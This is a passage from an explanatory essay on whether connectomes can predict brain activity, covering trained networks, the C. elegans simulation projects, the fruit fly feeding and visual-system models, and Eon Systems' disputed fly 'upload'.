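f(gainᵢ × (sum over j of Wᵢⱼ × activityⱼ) + biasᵢ)

where W is the grid of connections and f is a fixed curve. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million entries in W but only 2,000 gains and biases. The connectome therefore removes most of the unknowns. Training has to find the rest.

The remaining 2,000 are enough to let networks with the same wiring produce different activity. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a longer account of the same work, reports that the wiring and the task together often don't determine the activity. A student network can have the teacher's connections and perform its task while its neurons behave differently. So a correct connectome and correct behaviour don't guarantee that a brain model's neural activity matches the brain's.

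But when Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons, it also predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance. They tried this on several networks, including two that used real wiring from flies, one from the larval circuit that controls movement and one from the adult circuit for sense of direction. Without the connectome, the student failed to predict the unrecorded neurons.

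The rough reason is that if the student isn't given the wiring, a wrong connection in one place can offset a wrong gain in another. The student can then match every recorded neuron while the unrecorded ones do something else. With the wiring fixed, most of these errors can no longer offset each other, and each recorded neuron carries information about the cells that drive it.

The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the neurons' activity. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of five patterns, their dimensionality is five. A million neurons following mixtures of five patterns would need no more recordings. The theory also identifies which neurons are most worth recording.

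This is probably the best argument that connectomes will help to predict brain activity, and it doesn't depend on reading function straight from the wiring. But the student's task is easier than modelling a real brain. The student starts with the form of the teacher's equations and lacks only some of the numbers, whereas nobody has the full equations for a real neuron. Gap junctions missing from the map would also put errors into W itself. A circuit for one task may have few dimensions, but a whole brain during everyday behaviour may have a great many.

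### Seung, Movshon and the microprocessor

In April 2012, the journalists Robert Krulwich and Carl Zimmer moderated a public debate at Columbia University on the usefulness of connectomes. Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, had just published a book arguing that wiring makes people who they are. He told the audience that neuroscientists were too short-sighted, focused on their next paper about one small part of the system. He thought a full map would let them find the traces of memories and the faulty wiring behind disorders such as autism and schizophrenia.

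Anthony Movshon of New York University did not object to gathering data, but doubted that a connectome was the right data to gather. Noah Hutton reports in *Brain Brawl* that Movshon argued a map of one animal's synapses is at the wrong scale, because the large questions are about patterns of wiring and activity that different brains share. Movshon also said that seeing the connections would not explain how they produce a perception or a memory, and that the map would miss molecules inside the synapse that memories may depend on.

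Seung was right about practicality. He told the audience he hoped to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in his lifetime, and a team has now done it. Researchers have also used models built from the fly's wiring to identify neurons whose roles experiments then confirmed. Movshon's point about molecules still stands, because today's connectomes mostly leave them out. His doubt about moving from connections to an explanation has been harder to test, because nobody knows the right explanation for a brain.

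Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's early video game console used a nearly identical one. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, much as connectome teams trace neurons. Their reconstruction was accurate enough to simulate the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording then studied the simulation with standard neuroscience methods.

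First they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game, even though they do small, general jobs such as helping to add two numbers. A careless observer could wrongly conclude that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. The researchers also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting it. A method for simplifying the activity of all the transistors at once did detect the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Together, these analyses revealed far less about how a processor works than an electrical engineering student learns.

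This paper supports the case for connectomes on one important point, though people often cite it against them. The chip's wiring was enough to make a working copy, and Jonas and Kording say that their study would have been impossible without it. Running the copy did not require working out how the chip computes. Sandberg and Bostrom hope to run a copy of a brain in the same way.

The comparison with the brain does not extend to the parts, because the chip has one type of transistor and engineers know exactly how it responds to its inputs. Researchers lack that knowledge about neurons, and a copy would need it most. The chip also shows that wiring can reveal little about activity. The same transistors ran all three games because each game's instructions came from memory outside the processor.

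The study tested a particular set of methods on a chip that was only starting up three games, so it does not show that neuroscientists could never explain a brain from its connectome. Jonas and Kording suggest that they might have learned more from a task that made the chip repeat a single operation, and they warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains.

### Wiring and activity from the same animal

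Most of these disagreements are about how much an animal's own wiring improves predictions of its brain activity, which researchers could measure. Doing so requires an activity recording and a connectome from the same individual, because different animals can reach the same behaviour with different parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired datasets exceptionally rare. Even where they exist, the connectome often lacks the molecular details needed to identify cell and synapse types.

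The larval zebrafish is a promising candidate for combining a wiring map with recorded activity. Its brain is small and transparent enough for microscopes to record nearly all of it at once, using dyes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active. Researchers have imaged several whole larval brains at the level of synapses, and proofreading of the reconstructed wiring is under way. Reconstructing a neuron costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, compared with an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map. ZAPBench, a benchmark for predicting activity across a zebrafish's brain, uses a recording from one fish, and a wiring map of the same fish is in preparation.

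With both the map and the recordings, a modeller could fit a network to some of the recorded neurons and predict the activity of the rest. Repeating this with scrambled wiring would show how much the real connections contribute. If Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory is right, the real wiring should give clearly better predictions once a modest number of neurons had been recorded. If the scrambled wiring did equally well, the map would add little to the recordings. If both did badly, the likely cause would be the items missing from the grid or errors in the map.

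A good score would still leave some doubt, because no method yet captures every spike from more than 90% of a brain's neurons at once, and the glow that reveals activity in the fish is slower than the spikes. Models with different parameters can also fit the same passive recording but respond differently when neurons are switched on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experimenters to switch chosen neurons on or off as well as record activity.

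## The nematode worm: a complete map and no working copy

Nobody has copied the nervous system of *C. elegans*, and a lack of computing power can't explain why. This worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons (some sources count 300). Biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a model of the whole network. Yet existing models reproduce only a few of the worm's behaviours.

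### What the 1986 map contains

John White and his colleagues spent about 15 years on the map. It has roughly 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 synapses from neurons onto muscles, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the tracing, so they did it by hand, with coloured pens on printed photographs. A list of all these connections, at 8 bytes each, takes about 61 kilobytes and would just have fitted in that computer's memory.

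The map combines parts of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. It had a major gap in the ventral cord, which contains many of the motor neurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that some earlier researchers filled this gap by assuming, without justification, that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others. Biologists now have about ten connectomes from individual worms. Up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although the neurons that touch each other are mostly the same.

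Running the network takes very little computing. With LIF neurons, it needs at most 12 million FLOP/s. If every neuron had 100 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, it would need:

302 neurons × 100 compartments × 1.2 million FLOP/s ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

That is about 0.1% of the rated speed of the $699 graphics card from 2020.

### OpenWorm and Nemaload

Two teams published plans for ambitious worm models in the late 1990s, but neither team carried out its plan, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. In 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University released a model that responded to a virtual poke on the head. They didn't know the electrical properties of the neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that made the model react as a real worm would. This showed that suitable values existed, but not that the worm's neurons have them.

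OpenWorm grew out of a tweet on 1 January 2010, in which the engineer Giovanni Idili made a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience, joined him, and by 2011 they had a team working on an open-source model of the neurons, muscles and body. Electrode recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team estimated the others from similar channels in other species. The simulated neurons sent signals to the body but received none back, so the model worm could not sense the results of its own movements.

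The OpenWorm model can crawl, but in 2015 Larson told CNN that the project had come only 20 to 30% of the way to its goal. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* records his view that no model yet captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. He said a very simple network could make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but modellers had to retrain it to make the worm crawl backwards. Even then, they would not know whether the simulated worm reversed as often as a real one, or for the same reasons.

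David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought a project based on the connectome had the wrong data. In a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, he compared the connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. For his own project, Nemaload, he planned to use optogenetics, which involves genetically altering neurons so that light can switch them on or off. An automated system would stimulate individual neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the others responded, while a statistical program chose the most informative neuron to stimulate next.

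Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. When another user asked for probabilities, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation would exist by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by January 2020. He gave a 0.16% chance that the task was too hard to finish in that time. He set no formal test of success and said he would judge by whether the result satisfied him.

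He left the project in 2012. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a review posted on the same forum in 2021, quotes him saying he would not have had to cancel it if he had started with $1 million. The review found no working simulation from either project.

Both projects also started before the necessary tools were ready. The established way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it, which is practical for about three neurons at once. Much better fluorescent indicators of neural activity, and microscopes fast enough to follow them, arrived between 2013 and 2015. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) praise OpenWorm's modelling but conclude that "Data was the limiting factor all along." They add that the team could not have inferred the neurons' properties from the worm's behaviour,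 because many different combinations of properties produce the same behaviour.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

About a decade after Dalrymple left, a team at Princeton University carried out much of the experiment he had proposed. They stimulated single neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). Common combinations of light-sensitive proteins were poorly suited to this, as *TWISP* explains, so the researchers used an engineered strain of worm. Each of its neurons contains a protein that activates the cell under purple light, another that glows when calcium enters the cell (a sign of activity), and coloured labels that identify the neuron.

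The researchers immobilised a worm under the microscope and stimulated one neuron with a laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while recording activity in the rest of the head. Every 30 seconds they moved on to another neuron, usually chosen at random. Each session lasted up to 40 minutes, long enough for about 80 stimulations. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

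They couldn't compare these responses directly with synapse counts, because a signal may reach a neuron through several others. Instead they built a model from the connectome, using estimates from gene expression of whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and stimulated the same neurons in the model. The wiring had some predictive value. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one.

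Overall, though, the predictions were poor. Many directly wired pairs of neurons showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response. The model's R², a measure of how well predictions match the data, was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than assigning the average response to every pair.

Randi and colleagues then fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their measurements, without adding new connections. The match improved but remained poor, which suggests that wrong strengths and signs were not the model's only problem. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's artificial networks needed only a few recordings to predict the rest, but they started with a complete set of connections.

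Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment or the model. The engineered worms crawl at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their nervous systems may not work normally. The fit also relied on simplified equations. But the mismatch in the silent wired pairs doesn't depend on any model.

The team also tested whether their measurements could predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the connectome-based model did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best. That best score came from simulating activity in six neurons that the researchers had chosen because they improved the match, so the test was not completely independent.

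### Neuropeptides and signals outside the synapses

Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that drift to any neuron with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed to release neuropeptides and chemicals such as dopamine in this way. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded in the mutants, and the responses matched the wiring better, though still not well.

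The neuron RID shows why a connectome misses these signals. It has few outgoing synapses, and all of them are weak. The shortest wired routes from RID to three types of sensory neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes. Yet all three types responded strongly to RID in ordinary worms, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The team found 53 other pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only outside synapses, at about the same speed as the rest of the responding pairs.

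Neuropeptides can reverse the apparent effect of a connection. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide.

Biologists have started to map these signals. The worm's genome codes for more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 neuropeptide receptors. Beets and colleagues identified 461 combinations in which a neuropeptide activates a receptor. Researchers can combine these matches with data on which neurons make each peptide and receptor to draw a second network alongside the connectome. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues found that this network has separate modules and highly connected hubs. One predicted hub, AVD, also appeared often among Randi's 53 pairs, which is encouraging evidence that the network is real.

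These maps show which signals are possible, but a modeller would also need to know when each neuron releases its peptides, how far they travel and how long they act. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no worm simulation included neuropeptides.

The problem may be less severe in larger animals. Randi and colleagues note that peptides need to drift only a short distance in a worm, whereas a mammal's brain might limit their speed, strength and reach. Mammals also use neuropeptides, but their wiring may predict fast activity better than a worm's does.

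### What newer models reproduce

The wiring can be useful even in a crude model. According to a comment on the 2021 review, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used integrate-and-fire neurons and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. Their simulated worm reversed when it bumped into a wall, even though the model's neurons spike and few real worm neurons seem to.

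BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is much more detailed. It has 136 neurons divided into tiny compartments, 14 types of ion channel and a body with 96 muscles. Unlike OpenWorm, it sends information from the body and its surroundings back to the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real one does.

Most of BAAIWorm's settings are estimated or fitted to data, as the account by Zanichelli and colleagues shows. Its developers had electrode recordings for five of the neurons and set the properties of the other 131 by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those in recordings of real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the developers fitted BAAIWorm to these correlations,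 the match doesn't show that the model can predict new activity.

Other modellers have tried to explain less of the nervous system. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers about 15 neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, with input from more than 100 others. The model, whose parameters are constrained by whole-brain recordings, reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between the two directions. In a later version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the team stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time to make a map like Randi's. With no input, the network settled into a state that favoured forward crawling.

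*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's movements from its neural activity and its neural activity from its posture. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, which made it hard for the model's developers to learn how all of them interact, so they assumed that each neuron's activity depends on what the worm is doing, independently of the other neurons. This may work well for predicting or controlling movement, but the model is a simulation and not an emulation because it doesn't reproduce how the neurons affect one another.

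### How much more recording a predictive model needs

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks to predict worms' neural activity from past recordings, without using the wiring diagram. They pooled data from 284 worms, some moving freely and others immobilised, asleep or under stimulation. The networks trained on the first half of each recording and predicted the second half. This is a fairer test than matching the training data, but it doesn't show how well a network would predict the activity of a worm absent from that data.

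Zanichelli and colleagues report that the predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds, or 20 to 30 time steps of 0.7 seconds. For the type of network that improved fastest with more data, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. At that rate, predicting 180 steps (about two minutes of activity) instead of 20 would take 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms.

The estimate assumes that predicting nine times as far requires an error nine times smaller. Each doubling of the data divides the error by 1.57, so a ninefold reduction would take about 4.9 doublings, or about 30 times as much data. The estimate is uncertain because the trend may not continue that far. Even a network that predicted two minutes of activity might not predict what a worm would do if someone stimulated or removed a neuron.

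### More money and the plan to stimulate every neuron

Defenders of brain emulation can reply that nobody has seriously tried to copy a worm, which is partly true. Dalrymple wanted $1 million, while the Human Brain Project spent roughly €600 million. In 2011, Larson complained that government agencies had very little interest in funding the measurements a worm model needed. So the failures so far are weak evidence that copying a worm is impossible.

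They are much better evidence against the idea that computing power is the main obstacle. The computers were already fast enough, so more money would have paid for microscopes, engineered worms and people to run experiments. Even that might not have brought success by 2020, because some of the best tools were so new. NeuroPAL, the colour-coding system Randi's team used to identify neurons, dates from 2021.

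Haspel and colleagues have proposed a programme to collect the missing data. They want to learn each neuron's input-output function, a rule that predicts its activity from its current state and the activity of the cells that affect it. Randi's atlas gives only the average effect of stimulating one neuron, so it can't show, for instance, that a neuron responds only when two others are active together. The programme would therefore also stimulate neurons in combination.

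The plan is to automate the experiments:

- Fine channels carry ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope.
- Each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of containing a light-activated protein, so a flash over the whole worm activates only a few random neurons and needs no precise aiming.
- Software identifies the neurons by their colours and records their responses.
- Researchers map the wiring and important molecules in some of the same worms afterwards.

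With those odds, about 72% of worms would have one, two or three light-activated neurons. About 13% would have none and could serve as controls. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one microscope could process 50,000 worms a year. At that rate, it could record 8,400 worms in about two months. However, recordings from paralysed worms would not replace those from moving ones.

The programme could measure how each neuron affects every other, across about 90,000 pairs. Testing combinations is harder, because there are about 4.5 million ways to choose three neurons to stimulate together. A model would have to predict most of those responses from the responses to simpler stimulation. To test the model, Haspel and colleagues would compare a group of real worms with perhaps 1,000 simulated ones that vary naturally. Both groups should respond in the same way to any stimulation.

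Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody has published a budget for the programme. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes a related effort to map the worm's molecules, wiring and activity, and calls it a "first actual attempt".

Haspel and colleagues leave learning out of their initial goals because it takes longer than the few minutes their recordings would last. Worms can learn, for example, to associate a certain temperature with food. The 2021 review quotes a proposal for testing whether a copy preserves such a memory. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, then scan them and run a model of each worm. If the copies were good, each simulated worm would respond as its original had learned to and could also learn something new.

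## The fruit fly: what its connectome predicts

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that a connectome can reveal what a circuit does. Its wiring has yielded much better predictions than the worm's, which predicted activity poorly. Researchers have used the fly's connectome to identify neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts, clean its antennae or respond to movement, and most of the predictions they tested agreed with experiments on live flies.

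### A female map and a male map

The map of 139,255 neurons comes from FlyWire, which researchers have used since 2019 to proofread a reconstruction of one female fly's brain. The map leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into movements of the legs and wings.

A newer map, MaleCNS, covers both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives a total of 124 million synapses. That is 2.3 times FlyWire's total, though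 MaleCNS has only 20% more neurons. Much of the difference is probably due to better reconstruction, since FlyWire's map lacks more than half of the synapses its software detected.

In *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist describes simulating all 166,700 neurons on one consumer graphics card, 1.46 times faster than real time.

### From the taste of sugar to the mouthparts

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues has 127,400 LIF neurons that differ only in their wiring. Its only free parameter is the weight per synapse. No neuron fires by itself, so an experiment consists of switching on a few neurons and seeing which others fire.

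A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the long mouthpart it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When the researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only one of 100 versions. So the result depends on which connections are strong, not just on how many are.

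In the model, 47 neurons respond to sugar and can make MN9 fire on their own. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and trigger the proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight made MN9 fire.

For a less selective test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of live flies, one type at a time. They compared the results with what the model predicted when each type fired 50 times a second.

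| | Proboscis lifted in live flies | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Its "yes" predictions were more impressive, with ten of eleven correct even though only 14 of the 106 types lift the proboscis. The score also depends on how strongly the researchers stimulate the model's neurons. At 200 spikes a second, the model wrongly predicted a response from five more types.

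Some of the model's predictions surprised the researchers. Ir94e neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons. In live flies, activating the Ir94e neurons reduced the response to weak sugar and left the response to strong sugar largely intact, while activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped both responses.

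The grooming circuit provided another good test. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna make a fly clean it, partly through a neuron called aBN1. The JO-CE group of these neurons makes 103 synapses onto aBN1, and the JO-F group makes 78. The model predicted that only JO-CE would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from live flies confirmed this. In the model, JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its direct effect on aBN1, though this explanation still needs testing in flies. The prediction required following the signal through the whole network, because the direct connections alone suggest that both groups would activate aBN1.

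Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions in total, and 91% were correct. Without the 106-type screen, where most of the correct answers were "no", the figure is 84%.

The model's failed predictions suggest what it leaves out. In live flies, activating a neuron called Phantom lifts the proboscis, which the model did not predict. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives MN9, so Phantom may work in live flies by silencing Scapula. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea. In live flies, blocking Usnea's production of neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neuron. This suggests that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, and the wiring doesn't show those signals.

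The model also leaves out gap junctions, hunger and learning, and its creators don't expect its exact firing rates to be right. It is useful for finding which neurons carry a signal from a sense organ to a muscle, but it can't predict what a fly will do over the next minute.

The contrast with the worm comes partly from the questions researchers asked. Randi and colleagues wanted to know the size of the response between every pair of neurons in the worm's head. Most of the fly tests only checked whether a signal reaches a particular target, which a crude model can often predict correctly.

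### Training a visual system to detect motion

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties because nobody has measured each neuron individually. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used training to find these properties instead.

A fly's eye has hundreds of facets, and behind each one is a column of neurons with nearly the same wiring. The researchers combined several partial maps into one standard pattern and repeated it across 721 columns. This gave them a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The synapse counts fixed the relative strengths of connections between the same two types of cell, and data on gene activity supplied the signs. That left 734 unknown numbers:

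- a time constant and a resting voltage for each type of cell
- a multiplier for each pair of connected types, setting the strength of one synapse.

Without the connectome, they would have had to find more than a million.

The team fed video clips to the model's light-sensing cells and trained the 734 numbers so that a small second network could work out from the model's activity how each part of the image was moving. The second network received that activity from only a single instant, so the fly network had to detect the motion by comparing the present image with the recent past. A team member told Michigan Public (2024) that they wanted a detector that works the way the fly's does, not the best one possible.

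The team trained 50 versions without recordings of neural activity, then compared the ten that performed best with results from 26 published studies of real flies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting darker. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that two well-known cell families detect motion. These are T4, which responds to moving bright edges, and T5, which responds to moving dark ones.

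### What the task added to the wiring

A cell called T4c, which responds to upward motion, shows why training was necessary. It receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the image and slower inhibition from just above. Suppose a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to cross from one position to the other, and the inhibition arrives 50 milliseconds late. (These figures are only for illustration.)

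An edge moving upwards reaches the centre first and excites the cell at once. It reaches the upper position 50 milliseconds later, and the inhibition arrives 50 milliseconds after that, too late to stop the response. An edge moving downwards reaches the upper position first. The inhibition arrives 50 milliseconds later, just as the edge reaches the centre, so it cancels the excitation.

The connectome shows where the excitation and inhibition come from, but not how long each takes to arrive. A network with the wrong delays can't distinguish upward from downward motion, so it does badly at the task, and training moves the delays towards values that work. If the real circuit evolved to do the same task, those values are likely to resemble the fly's.

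Lappalainen and colleagues tested this by removing information from the model.

| What the model had | Preference for brighter or darker | Whether T4 and T5 distinguish directions | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for the 734 numbers | accurate | poor | poor |
| Partners and signs but no synapse counts, with training | accurate | accurate | poor |

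Preferences for brightening or darkening came mostly from the wiring and from whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Predicting motion detection also required training on the task, and predicting the correct direction further required the synapse counts.

Even with all of these, training did not always produce the fly's solution. In some of the 50 versions T4c preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in the rest it had no preference. The upward group performed best, but its average error was only 0.4% lower than the downward group's. In the downward group, two of the cells that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. An experimenter who recorded T4c alone could therefore reject the wrong versions and learn how those two inhibitory cells behave. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found something similar in artificial networks, where recording a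 few neurons helped to predict the rest.

The method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Researchers chose motion detection because decades of experiments had shown that these cells contribute to it. For much of the brain, nobody could specify an equivalent task. John Tuthill of the University of Washington told The Transmitter that most published connectome models had predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained.

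Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University have also found limits to connectome-based models within the visual system. They report that the models predict much of what its cells respond to, but not always correctly, and that two types of cell can share inputs without responding alike. Clandinin compares the models to a pointillist painting, which looks clear from a distance but not when the viewer examines a single dot.

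### The compass ring

The fly's compass is the circuit whose wiring comes closest to directly showing what it does. Its neurons form a ring, and each position represents a direction the fly might face. Neurons excite others nearby, and the circuit inhibits those further round. Theorists call this arrangement a ring attractor.

Take a ring of eight neurons, each either on or off. Every active neuron adds 1 to its own input and to that of its two neighbours, and subtracts 1 from the input of the other five. A neuron is on if its total is above zero. Suppose neurons 3, 4 and 5 are on:

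- Neuron 4 gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it stays on.
- Neurons 3 and 5 each get 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so they stay on.
- Neurons 2 and 6 each get 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so they stay off.
- Neurons 1, 7 and 8 each get −3, so they stay off.

The patch of activity stays where it is and would be just as stable anywhere else on the ring, so its position can store a direction. When the fly turns, other neurons move the patch around the ring to match the turn.

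Someone who saw this wiring for the first time could guess that the circuit stores an angle, but they would still need to know how strong the inhibition is. If it were zero, neurons 2 and 6 would each get an input of 1 and switch on, then their neighbours would switch on, until the whole ring was active. But simulating the circuit doesn't seem to require very detailed model neurons, since Shiu and colleagues note that an LIF model similar to theirs accurately reproduced the compass's activity.

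The shape of another ring in the fly's navigation centre suggests that the circuit can remember a direction, but researchers had to record from live flies to learn when it does so. Infobae's *Por qué el cerebro de una mosca puede explicar cómo funciona* (2026) describes how Katherine Nagel's laboratory at New York University recorded from flies walking on a floating ball while a tube blew air at them. When the researchers added the smell of vinegar, the flies turned into the wind and kept going for several seconds after the smell had gone. Two types of neuron in the ring, PFG and hΔK, had a patch of activity that marked the direction. The PFG patch follows the compass all the time, while the hΔK patch appears only when the fly walks straight, and then stays fixed. A group of nine inhibitory neurons on each side of the brain controls when the hΔK patch appears, becoming less active during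 the smell and more active when the fly strays off course.

### Why fly circuits suit this method

Fly circuits are stereotyped, meaning much the same in every fly. Researchers have sorted the 166,700 neurons of MaleCNS into 11,710 types recognisable in other flies, an average of about 14 neurons per type. According to UKRI, about 95% of the brain's cells are common to both sexes.

Because flies share the same types of neuron, researchers can map one fly and test the predictions in others. Shiu and colleagues used strains of fly in which light activates the same type of neuron in every animal. Lappalainen and colleagues could compare their model with 26 studies because a T4 cell in one fly does the same job as a T4 cell in another. The repeated columns of the fly's visual system also allowed tens of thousands of neurons in the model to share 734 parameters.

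Most neurons in a mammal's cortex have no such exact counterpart in another animal, and experience changes the connections between them. So a map of one mouse's brain can't be combined as easily with recordings from another, and no general task would reveal what a particular mouse has learned. Flies learn too, but the successful models cover feeding, grooming and motion detection, which work without much training. A fly's memory of which smells came with food would be a harder test of these models.

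Fly circuits also seem to work fairly independently of one another. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analysed a simplified mathematical model of the fly brain and found that small groups of neurons explained its activity best. Stimulating one group had little effect on neurons outside it. If real flies work the same way, a model can get the feeding circuit right and most of the rest of the brain wrong.

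In the fly, stereotypy has made wiring useful enough to suggest functions that nobody had observed. Stereotypy is not enough by itself, because the worm's neurons are even easier to identify from one animal to the next. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used connections alone to predict that six types of visual cell help the fly recognise shapes by detecting the orientation of edges, and he left this for experimenters to test.

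### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

On 7 March 2026, the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems announced what it called the first brain upload to show several behaviours. The next day it wrote that it had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). Eon's video shows a virtual fly that walks, stops to clean itself and eats slices of banana, next to an animation of its brain activity. Philip Shiu, who led work on the 2024 brain model, is Eon's head of engineering.

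Eon Systems' technical post *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the virtual fly works. Virtual dust or sugar activates sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the program converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands for NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

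| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Route from dust or sugar sensors to output neurons | the connectome, through Shiu's model |
| Choice of output neurons | earlier experiments on flies, such as those linking DNa01 and DNa02 to turning |
| How strongly each output neuron affects the body | Eon's engineers, who set it by hand |
| Leg movements for walking | software trained to imitate real flies |
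| Activity in the visual system | Lappalainen's model, though it had little effect on behaviour |

The connectome therefore helped to choose what the fly did, but not how it moved its legs. In a real fly, the nerve cord controls the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Eon simulated none of the cord's roughly 15,000 neurons. The critique argues that a short script with rules such as "if dust, groom" would have produced much the same video. It accepts that the technical post was open about these limits, but says that far more people saw the claim that a fly had been uploaded.

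Supporters of brain emulation objected too. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system was not a full copy of a fly and might be better called a digital twin or an embodied model.

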